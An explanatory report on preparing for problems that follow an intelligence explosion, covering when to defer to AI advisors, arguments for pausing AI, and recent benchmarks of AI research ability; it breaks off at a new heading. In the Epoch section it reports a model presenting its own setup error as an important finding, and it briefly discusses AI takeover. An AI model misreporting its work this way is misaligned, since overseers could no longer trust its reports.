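# Preparing now for the problems that follow an intelligence explosion, and whether it can work

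## What preparing for the period after an intelligence explosion means

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. People who expect one have mostly worried that humans would lose control of the resulting systems. But an intelligence explosion could also bring forward many other problems, such as who may claim resources in space, what people owe to digital minds, and how to stop whoever controls the most powerful AI from taking over a country. Preparing for the period after an intelligence explosion means working on those problems beforehand. Few people do so yet, and even those who think the problems are serious disagree about whether such early work can succeed.

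### How an intelligence explosion would work

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

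*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives a current version of the argument, describing an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the research workforce, which then builds even better systems. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put a better system to work almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

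Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems do all of the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research labour than the next one requires. The pace holds steady when *r* is 1 and slows when it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

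Other constraints may well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion consistent with the evidence, but they call that evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### A century in a decade

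Most of the problems discussed here would come from the effects of very capable AI on the rest of science and industry. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Estimates from early 2025 suggest that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the hardware available for running models was growing about two and a half times a year. So once AI systems contribute as much research as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

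More research effort does not bring proportionally more discoveries, because the easy ones are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

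The step from thinking to technology is the most open to challenge. Drug trials take time however clever the people who run them, and laboratories cost money. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, but the size of that allowance is a guess. Their conservative scenario still exceeds it a thousand times over. They also expect uneven progress, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology far ahead of particle physics and drug development. Their claim is about total progress, and some fields might hardly speed up.

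"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 runs ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima about three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

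Faster technological progress causes problems because some things do not speed up with it, above all human thought, learning and negotiation, and institutions with fixed calendars. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. To illustrate the mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second thought experiment, in which the past century's technology arrives at its actual speed but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

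### Disagreement about the premise

This report assumes that an intelligence explosion will happen, but some experts reject that assumption. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that a fast takeoff follows. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate every task they know how to specify while the whole process still depends on human judgment between tasks. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

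METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of the best outside evidence so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A doubling is well short of an explosion, so Naam could accept it without giving up the argument.

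Only a minority of people who work on the subject seem to reject the idea of an intelligence explosion outright. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, though 16 of the interviews included some technical scepticism about explosive growth. Academics were more doubtful than staff at the leading companies. The sample was small and not random, and the paper gives reasons to discount both groups' views: companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, and academics risk ridicule for raising the topic.

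Much of the dispute is about speed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that each claim in the debate combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there, and that someone can hold the first without the second. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario matters. It contains no self-improvement loop, so someone who sides with Naam could still expect a century of progress in a decade if AI comes to match human researchers. In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) concedes that the explosion may never come but argues that even a 10% chance of such rapid change would justify preparing.

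### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They list ten that an intelligence explosion would raise:

- AI takeover: AI systems with goals of their own disempower the people who are supposed to control them.
- Highly destructive technologies: new bioweapons, swarms of tiny drones and much larger nuclear arsenals make a global catastrophe more likely.
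- Power-concentrating mechanisms: automated armies and bureaucracies let a ruler, company or country dominate without needing anyone's cooperation.
- Value lock-in mechanisms: surveillance, permanently loyal AI and unbreakable commitments let a group make its values last indefinitely.
- AI agents and digital minds: societies have to set rules for AI agents and decide what protections or rights digital beings should have.
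- Space governance: those who first reach resources in the Solar System, and later other stars, may keep them for good.
- New competitive pressures: races reward the most reckless, blackmail gets easier, and people hand over more of society's functions to AI.
- Epistemic disruption: AI changes how people reason together, for the worse through mass persuasion or for the better through fact-checking and forecasting.
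- Abundance: huge gains in wealth may reach everyone or only a few.
- Unknown unknowns: technologies and ideas arrive that nobody has yet imagined.

Only AI takeover is directly about keeping AI under control, and it already has a large literature. The other nine are post-explosion problems, meaning problems other than AI escaping human control that become pressing during or after an intelligence explosion. The definition includes "during" because a group might use AI to seize a government well before AI reaches its full strength. Many of these problems are not really about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which had little to do with steam engines.

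These problems overlap with the problem of keeping control of AI. If people voluntarily hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, they may lose control without any takeover. Legal rights for digital minds could make a takeover less likely by giving AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals, or easier by letting them start from a stronger position. People working on digital minds therefore can't ignore the control problem, even if it is not their subject.

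### What early work can produce

Early work is research, drafting, relationship-building or training that people do before an intelligence explosion to help with the problems that follow it.

One way to prepare is to produce research findings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work on digital minds at present is research into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. For example, such research can show that giving each running copy of an AI system one vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest, even though it seems the obvious way to extend democracy to them.

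Early work can also produce draft rules or plans that are specific enough to adopt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions on claiming space resources that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest that governments agree in advance on what marks the start of the explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes making any new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. Chan and colleagues want governments to have emergency plans ready for several kinds of extreme AI progress.

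Preparing can include making agreements and building relationships with other parties. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But a draft treaty would be of little use if the officials on each side had no reason to trust one another.

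Preparation also includes training people. MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least a few people to know each challenge deeply, and they want civil servants to gain experience with AI advice before they have to rely on it. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and these could serve partly as training.

Finally, early work can produce tools and data that improve later advice from AI advisors, which are AI systems that can do research and give strategic advice at least as well as leading human experts. People can collect data on a neglected subject, write well-defined questions for AI systems to work on, or build versions of these advisors secure enough for sensitive government offices. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting useful advice even a few months sooner could be enormously valuable during an intelligence explosion.

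These products have different weaknesses. AI advisors may be able to reproduce a research finding quickly, but they cannot reproduce the trust two negotiators have built over a decade. A signed agreement is harder to replace than a research paper, so it does more damage if it rests on a mistake.

### Four doubts, and the decisions that follow

There are four main reasons to doubt that early work can succeed. People doing it get little feedback, and may not learn that they were wrong until it is too late to correct it. AI advisors may soon do the same work better and much faster. An immature idea may become fixed in law, institutions, AI training or a field's assumptions, and outlast the reasons for it. Drawing attention to how powerful or valuable something will be may encourage others to race for it.

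People preparing now first have to decide whether a problem can wait until AI advisors are available to help. That depends on what those advisors will be able to do and whether the right people will be able to use them in time. If the problem can't wait, they have to decide whether a year of work on it is worthwhile, and how to check along the way whether the work is any good. They then have to decide when to put a proposal forward, how to keep it open to revision, and how publicly to discuss it. The work will also need the trust of those it affects, and people with the right training in the right positions. Both take years to build, so in practice that effort has to start well before the earlier decisions are settled.

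## Deciding which problems can wait for AI advisors

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, see little point in preparing for what follows it. They think the only job worth doing now is alignment: making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this reasoning as an objection to their own thesis:

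1. Superintelligence will be either aligned or misaligned.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and people will never get to deal with post-explosion problems.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems.
4. So only alignment needs work now.

This is an argument for deferral, which means leaving a problem alone now in the expectation that AI advisors will help solve it later.

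Estimates of how likely an AI takeover is differ enormously, but they don't settle which problems can wait. Someone who puts the chance at 50% still needs a plan for the other half of cases, and that plan depends on whether aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. AI could also be only partly aligned. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) points out that such AI could take most power away from people without killing them.

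### Where waiting makes sense

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some kinds of work. Suppose AI will soon be far better than chemists at discovering drugs. Drugs that chemists find now would still help patients who fall ill before that AI arrives, but the AI would then find so many more, so quickly, that the earlier ones would add little to the total. The chemists' search is therefore worth less if the AI arrives sooner.

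The example works because of features that many other problems lack. A drug discovered in ten years cures people as well as one discovered today, so the only loss from waiting is the delay. The obstacle is missing knowledge, which AI can supply, and nearly everyone will want the drug once it exists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes what people want, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, since they could affect other problems.

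### Problems that come before good advice

Some problems will need decisions before AI can help much with them. AI might disrupt how a society reasons together before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption. Or a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive even earlier than AI takeover, since AI systems can seize power more easily on behalf of willing people who already have a lot of it.

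That comparison is persuasive, but the case for waiting depends on whether the power grab would come before good AI advice. AI that could help run a coup might also be able to advise a parliament on preventing one. The better reason for acting early is that a parliament needs time to agree on safeguards, pass them and build the bodies that enforce them, while plotters can move as soon as their tools are good enough. The plotters may also have better AI than the parliament.

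People can sometimes postpone a problem, but doing so takes early work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least not for a time or without wide approval, so that people could first use superintelligence to think about how to govern settlement. Countries would have to negotiate that agreement before the probes are ready to launch.

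### Chances that close early

A problem has a closing window if the chance to influence it will end before AI advisors are able or available to help. The problem itself may still be a long way off.

The chance to influence a problem can end when somebody sets a precedent. Governments are already forming rules and norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries would probably make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had stayed in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

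One durable treaty doesn't show that treaties generally last, and a country that has suddenly become much stronger may ignore rules it accepted when it was weaker. Some critics go further and argue that the effects of almost anything people do now will eventually disappear, with human extinction as the main exception. MacAskill responds to them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of that paper, lists developments that could make early choices last, including institutions that AI enforces, a global concentration of power and the widespread settlement of space. MacAskill is not very confident that these things will happen. If they do, a precedent set today would only have to survive until one of them fixed it in place.

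Some problems also cannot wait for AI advisors because negotiation and human learning do not speed up along with technology. New institutions and treaties can take years to set up, and leaders who have not learned the background beforehand may be unable to catch up once the intelligence explosion is under way.

A problem can wait for AI advice only if there will be enough time after the advice arrives to complete the steps that AI cannot shorten. If usable advice arrives in *A* years, those steps take *L* years, and the problem must be solved within *P* years, then *A* + *L* must be no more than *P*. Suppose advice arrives in five years and the problem must be solved within eight. If the steps take two years, people can wait for the advice and still finish a year early. If the steps take four years, people have to start within four years, a year before the advice arrives.

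Nobody knows the real numbers, but if AI progresses faster than expected, the advice and the problem both arrive sooner, while ratifying a treaty takes as long as ever. If everything except the two years of unavoidable steps happened twice as fast, the advice would come in two and a half years and the problem in four, and people who waited for the advice would finish half a year late. A faster explosion therefore makes it more urgent to start slow work, even though the advisors also arrive sooner.

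Another kind of opportunity ends when people take up positions of power. Political terms usually last years, company chiefs often stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or more. Whoever holds these positions when superintelligence arrives will decide what to use it for, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want to help more responsible people into them beforehand. This is hard to act on because rival camps each think their own candidates are the responsible ones, and a small group has little influence over who wins an election.

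They make a more specific proposal for machine learning researchers, who could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Researchers have this leverage because AI developers need them, and they will lose most of it once AI automates their work.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Rival countries might promise now to share power later, and almost everyone in the United States might agree that no person or tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will have more reason to resist such limits. AI advisors could draft a good agreement then, but whoever had the advantage would have no reason to sign it.

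### Early choices that change the advice

Even when a problem can wait for AI advisors, somebody has to make sure that good advice arrives, that it reaches the right people and that they act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early work can affect all three.

Better data and more secure systems can make useful AI advice available sooner, but procurement rules may keep officials from using it. Decision-makers may also be slow to trust it, since even now they often choose loyal friends over impartial experts.

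Early work can also affect what the advisors are like. An advisor might help a politician with any selfish plan, or only with plans that benefit others, and it might flatter its users or challenge them. Developers make some of these choices in a model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave, and the choices could carry over to much more capable systems. The first project in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is an independent organisation to test such traits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people in a competitive market to prefer honest and reliable models, so developers may face some pressure to build them anyway. But some customers, such as a ruler who wants flattery, could push the other way.

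Whether a problem can wait also depends on who will have access to superintelligent advice. It might be only the leaders of a few companies, or it might be almost everyone. If only a small group has access, other people may find it hard to hold that group to account.

Bentham's Bulldog also warns that leaders may ignore correct advice. People who become convinced that they should give up meat or donate to effective charities mostly carry on as before. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to imagine world leaders agreeing if AI advisors recommended something as strange as filling the universe with happy digital minds. This is a guess about future politicians, but it exposes a gap in the argument for deferral, because finding the answer to a problem doesn't ensure that leaders will act on it.

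### Questions to ask of any problem

These exceptions can be put in order, with the questions that most quickly rule out waiting near the top:

1. Will the problem demand a decision before good AI advice is available to the people who have to make it? If so, either work on it now or look for a way to postpone it, and start on the postponement now.
2. Is somebody about to set a rule, fill a position or gain an advantage that will be hard to reverse? If so, work on that part before it happens.
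3. Which steps would still take years with excellent advice? Count back from the date of the problem, and start those steps now if the answer falls before the advisors arrive.
4. Will the people who control the advisors want to solve the problem, and will they act on what they hear? If that is doubtful, work on access, on the character of the advisors or on the incentives of those in charge.
5. If none of this applies, leave the problem for later, but keep a few people informed about it and set a date to ask the questions again.

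It is best to ask these questions about parts of a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort whole problems, and by their sorting very few can wait. They suggest that takeover risk, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and epistemic disruption could all arrive too early for AI advisors to help. They list concentration of power again among the problems with closing windows, along with competitive pressures, value lock-in, digital minds and space governance. That covers eight of their ten grand challenges, all but abundance and the unknown unknowns, so the sorting gives a funder little help in choosing. Splitting a problem into parts is more useful. With a treaty, for example, AI could probably draft the text later, but diplomats may need to start building support for it now.

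### Dickens's case against research

Someone can oppose leaving these problems to AI advisors and still doubt that research will solve them. The blogger Michael Dickens (2025) argues in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* that if AI transforms the world within ten years, ordinary research will not solve them in time. He lists eight: misuse, getting AI to take account of animals, AI welfare, extreme suffering caused by conflict, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent people, and moral error.

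Dickens thinks nobody working on these problems can tell how much progress they are making or how much work remains. Some comparable problems in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years, so Dickens doesn't expect much in the next ten. Most research also addresses only one of the problems, but there are several, and getting even one wrong could be catastrophic.

If people had an 80% chance of solving each of eight independent problems, they would have only about a 17% chance of solving them all. Raising the chance for one problem to 90% would lift the total to about 19%, while raising all eight to 85% would lift it to about 27%. So Dickens has good reason to prefer work that helps with every problem at once, and MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving decision-making in general for much the same reason. Work on a single problem still has some value, though. The calculation also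 treats every failure as equally fatal, when a rich world with permanent mass unemployment might still be a good place to live.

Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research:

- **Research on which approach to take.** Dickens's own essay is an example. This is useful while people are unsure what to do, but its value soon falls, because at some point they have to choose a strategy and follow it.
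- **A pause in frontier AI development.** AI companies are at least working on alignment, whereas Dickens says they almost entirely ignore the other problems, which makes a pause more necessary. On the other hand, most people care little about subjects such as AI welfare or the suffering of wild animals, so the extra time might not help. An aligned superintelligence might even handle them better than humans would.
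- **Human-level AI first, and superintelligence later.** People would use human-level AI to solve the problems before going further. They would still have to stop before an intelligence explosion, and Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy.
- **Superintelligence that solves the problems itself.** Developers would have to train AI in philosophy without a reliable way to mark its work. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but Dickens doubts that they can tell whether Kant was better than Hume. The AI would also have to act on its conclusions. Moral philosophers nearly all agree that factory farming is wrong, and it continues. Dickens knew of nobody working on this approach full-time.

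Dickens ends by favouring a pause because the other approaches look even worse, despite doubts about whether people could achieve one and whether it would help. Many researchers would find this too pessimistic, but Dickens also makes the modest and reasonable request that people who write research agendas explain why research is the right response, and what they would do if time is short or the problems prove intractable.

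### Whether a pause is the answer

Dickens's follow-up essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, argues against deferral. A superintelligence must either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning that it follows its controllers' instructions and lets them change its goals. If its values are fixed, people have to solve the relevant moral questions before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can put off the moral questions, but they have to solve the concentration of power in advance, because the first person to control it could use it to take over the world.

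One reader replied that this is a false choice, because developers could build an AI that refuses to help with power grabs but lets its values change when several parties approve the change through a legitimate process. Dickens answered that even a single fixed value must be specified accurately, because nobody could correct a mistake later. The reader's proposal is a third option, but it still doesn't let people leave the whole problem to AI advisors. They would have to design the approval process and get developers to adopt it before superintelligence arrives. The reader favours a pause or a large slowdown anyway.

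A pause also raises practical problems. A reader who researches inequality and the concentration of power told Dickens in December 2025 that they wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, though they could see some ways to reduce inequality. Another reader, a volunteer lobbyist, reported winning over a member of Congress and two Arizona state legislators. That shows that a determined person can get legislators to listen, but an international agreement would take much more. Dickens still favoured a pause in August 2026, according to the archive of the newsletter Philosophical Multicore. The title of an essay from the following month predicts that people would probably end a pause too early, with fatal results.

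Whether a short pause is worthwhile depends on how the benefits grow with time. If each doubling of the available time brings the same benefit, then stretching an explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and is far easier. If people must completely solve several hard problems before any of the work brings a benefit, a short pause achieves little. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the fastest period of change, for example through mandatory safety testing or by giving a cautious country a comfortable lead. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill asks the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to work on neglected subjects such as AI welfare, AI character and the concentration of power. MacAskill therefore treats a slowdown as one part of his programme, while Dickens puts a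 pause ahead of the other work.

### Philosophy or politics

Several of Dickens's critics deny that most of these problems are philosophical. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one reader agreed that progress on moral error and parts of AI welfare is hard to measure, but thought the other problems could be solved. Getting AI systems to care about animals, in this reader's view, is largely a matter of governance. Another reader went further in response to the follow-up essay, arguing that once people can align AI with someone's values, the remaining question is whose values to use, which makes the task an extremely high-stakes version of getting the right person elected president. Dickens replied that the people who win such struggles tend to want power, so good outcomes are very unlikely.

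If the critics are right, Dickens has less reason to compare these problems with 300 years of slow philosophy. But their reply is also a reason not to wait, because a contest over who controls AI, unlike a difficult question in ethics, may be over before AI advisors can help the losing side.

A third LessWrong reader restated the argument for deferral, which is that an autonomous superintelligence with adequate values will probably solve the other problems too. Dickens responded that "alignment" can mean either that AI does what people want, or that AI works out what is ethical and behaves accordingly. Dickens thinks that almost everyone in the field works on AI that does what people want, and that such AI will solve a moral problem only if the people in charge want it solved. This seriously weakens the argument for deferral, which is most plausible for AI that works out what is ethical.

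### Whether AI will make the research obsolete

Some critics say that AI will soon do this work better. In March 2026 a commenter named calebp told Dickens that if humans can make progress on these problems, then human-level AI can too, and that superintelligence will be better at philosophy than current humans almost by definition. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI could be superhuman in other fields and still be poor at philosophy. Calebp can't settle this by definition, because AI systems develop unevenly, and a system might transform the economy before it could do good philosophy. But if AI advisors match leading experts in a subject, as the term implies, calebp is surely right about research in that subject.

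The post *the future will be weirder than that* applies similar reasoning to projects on AI and animals that a funder had invited, including workshops to teach people how to use AI. The workshops lose value as AI improves and becomes easier to use, and they become irrelevant once AI surpasses human workers. Instead of waiting, the post recommends funding work aimed at superintelligence itself, on the view that the period before it will probably be short. Work on a passing stage of AI is much more likely to become obsolete than work on what comes after.

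80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* concedes that research into the largest questions about the future may get easier with more information and better AI tools. It argues for starting anyway, because nobody knows which risks will be most urgent or when best to act on them, and because AI progress is too uneven for anyone to count on automating the research soon. It therefore recommends that some people look ahead while others deal with more immediate dangers. This is a good argument for having some such researchers, of whom there are probably only dozens. It is a much weaker argument for any particular project, whose proponents still have to show that its results will matter before AI can produce them.

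### How a wrong decision shows itself

People who wrongly defer a problem usually discover the mistake from later events. Diplomats might adopt a treaty that nobody has examined with an intelligence explosion in mind, or a government might give someone a powerful post for the next five years. Sometimes the AI advice exists, but the official who needs it is not allowed to use it. By then it may be too late to act, so anyone who defers a problem should decide in advance which earlier events, such as the start of treaty talks, would make them return to it.

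Signs that early work was unnecessary appear more gradually. AI tools start producing in an afternoon what took a researcher several months, or the researcher spends more time updating old reports for new AI systems than learning anything. A team can check for this by regularly testing the latest AI model on a question the team has answered in unpublished work. If the model does as well, the team should move to work AI can't yet do, such as building support for a proposal. The check is less reliable in philosophy, where the team may not be able to tell which answer is better.

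Starting work on a problem too early mostly wastes people's time, which matters when so few people do this work. It does more harm if the work has already persuaded a government to adopt a rule that AI advisors would have warned against. Starting too late may do no harm if another chance comes along, but nobody can count on a second chance to stop a group that already controls the most capable AI.

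## Judging what AI advisors can do, and making their help usable sooner

How long a problem can wait depends on when good AI advice will reach the people who need it. In late 2026, AI systems outperform experts at some parts of research but are still worse at judging which research is worth doing. Most of the problems that follow an intelligence explosion require that kind of judgement. People can get good advice sooner by collecting data, framing questions and preparing officials to use the advice.

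### How well AI does research

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI could take over its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, including drafting short research reports, designing studies and investigating AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

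Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, and an official who read only the conclusion could not have noticed the error.

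Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability, so a model's general score is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a good reason not to let an AI system be the only judge of its own advice.

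OpenAI's figures for its own research show fast improvement from a modest level. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the share of all their work that agents could do is probably lower. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from another of Epoch's tests.

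AI does much better when somebody else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and interpret the results. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much.

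That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency. With 24 experts spread over eight problems, "the best expert" means the best of about three. The trend also depends heavily on the measure, so someone using this test to estimate when AI advisors will arrive could get two very different dates. The leading models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by final score, with no recent acceleration.

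AI's ability to choose research problems and methods is harder to test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents picked similar broad directions but suggested quite different concrete approaches. The benchmark counts this difference as a failing, which it probably is, but an agent with a better idea than anything the researchers published would also score badly.

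Of the skills at which AI has caught up with human experts, forecasting is the closest to strategy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. These questions have answers within months, so bot developers soon find out what works. Nobody gets feedback that quickly on long-range predictions, such as whether a treaty will still hold in thirty years.

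### Strategy and philosophy

AI learns fastest on tasks where its answers can be checked automatically. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones succeed. AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. No such check exists for a proposal on the rights of digital minds or a plan for two rival countries to share power.

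Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, try to measure how well models handle questions of this sort, where evidence is scarce and people have to rely on argument. Sixty percent of the index tests whether a model can tell strong arguments from weak ones. The researchers collected 560 short texts defending positions in subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them, and rated the arguments by hand. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

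Another 20% tests consistency. If one copy of a model estimates the probability of an event and another copy estimates the probability that both that event and a second one occur, the second estimate should not be higher. The final 20% is multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations where an AI system deals with copies of itself or with accurate predictions of its own behaviour.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The highest realistic score is about 91, because the experts disagree among themselves and even ideal ratings of the arguments would earn only about 85:

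0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Models' scores have risen at a steady rate since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on rating arguments in about a year.

A model that reached the ceiling would not necessarily be an AI advisor. It would agree with the raters about as well as they agree with one another. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Other researchers independently rated some of them and mostly agreed with Cooper, so the ratings are not just one person's taste. But the raters are a small group of people who think about similar questions, and the test cannot show whether a model reasons better than they do. Rating somebody else's argument is also probably easier than devising a good strategy.

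Judging plans seems to be harder for models than judging arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time on those pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models at general tasks.

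With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. The task was also hard for humans, and the researchers' estimated agreement before they discussed the proposals was only 53%. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by having them discuss their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs with a clear gap in quality. Real research agendas involve many choices between proposals that are closer in quality, and for those it may be unclear which judgement a model should match.

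Most tests of moral reasoning measure whether a model's values match people's (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026, *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*), and few measure whether it can reason from a principle to a verdict. For advice on what people owe to digital minds, the reasoning matters more, because most people have no settled values on the subject for a model to match.

Someone deciding what to defer can conclude that AI can already take on short-range forecasts, data analysis and experiments on a problem that people have defined, as long as a person checks the results. It can't yet take over choosing which problem to study or which strategy to recommend. The tests of arguments and proposals date from August 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so anyone relying on these findings should look for newer test results every few months.

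### What AI needs before people hand decisions over
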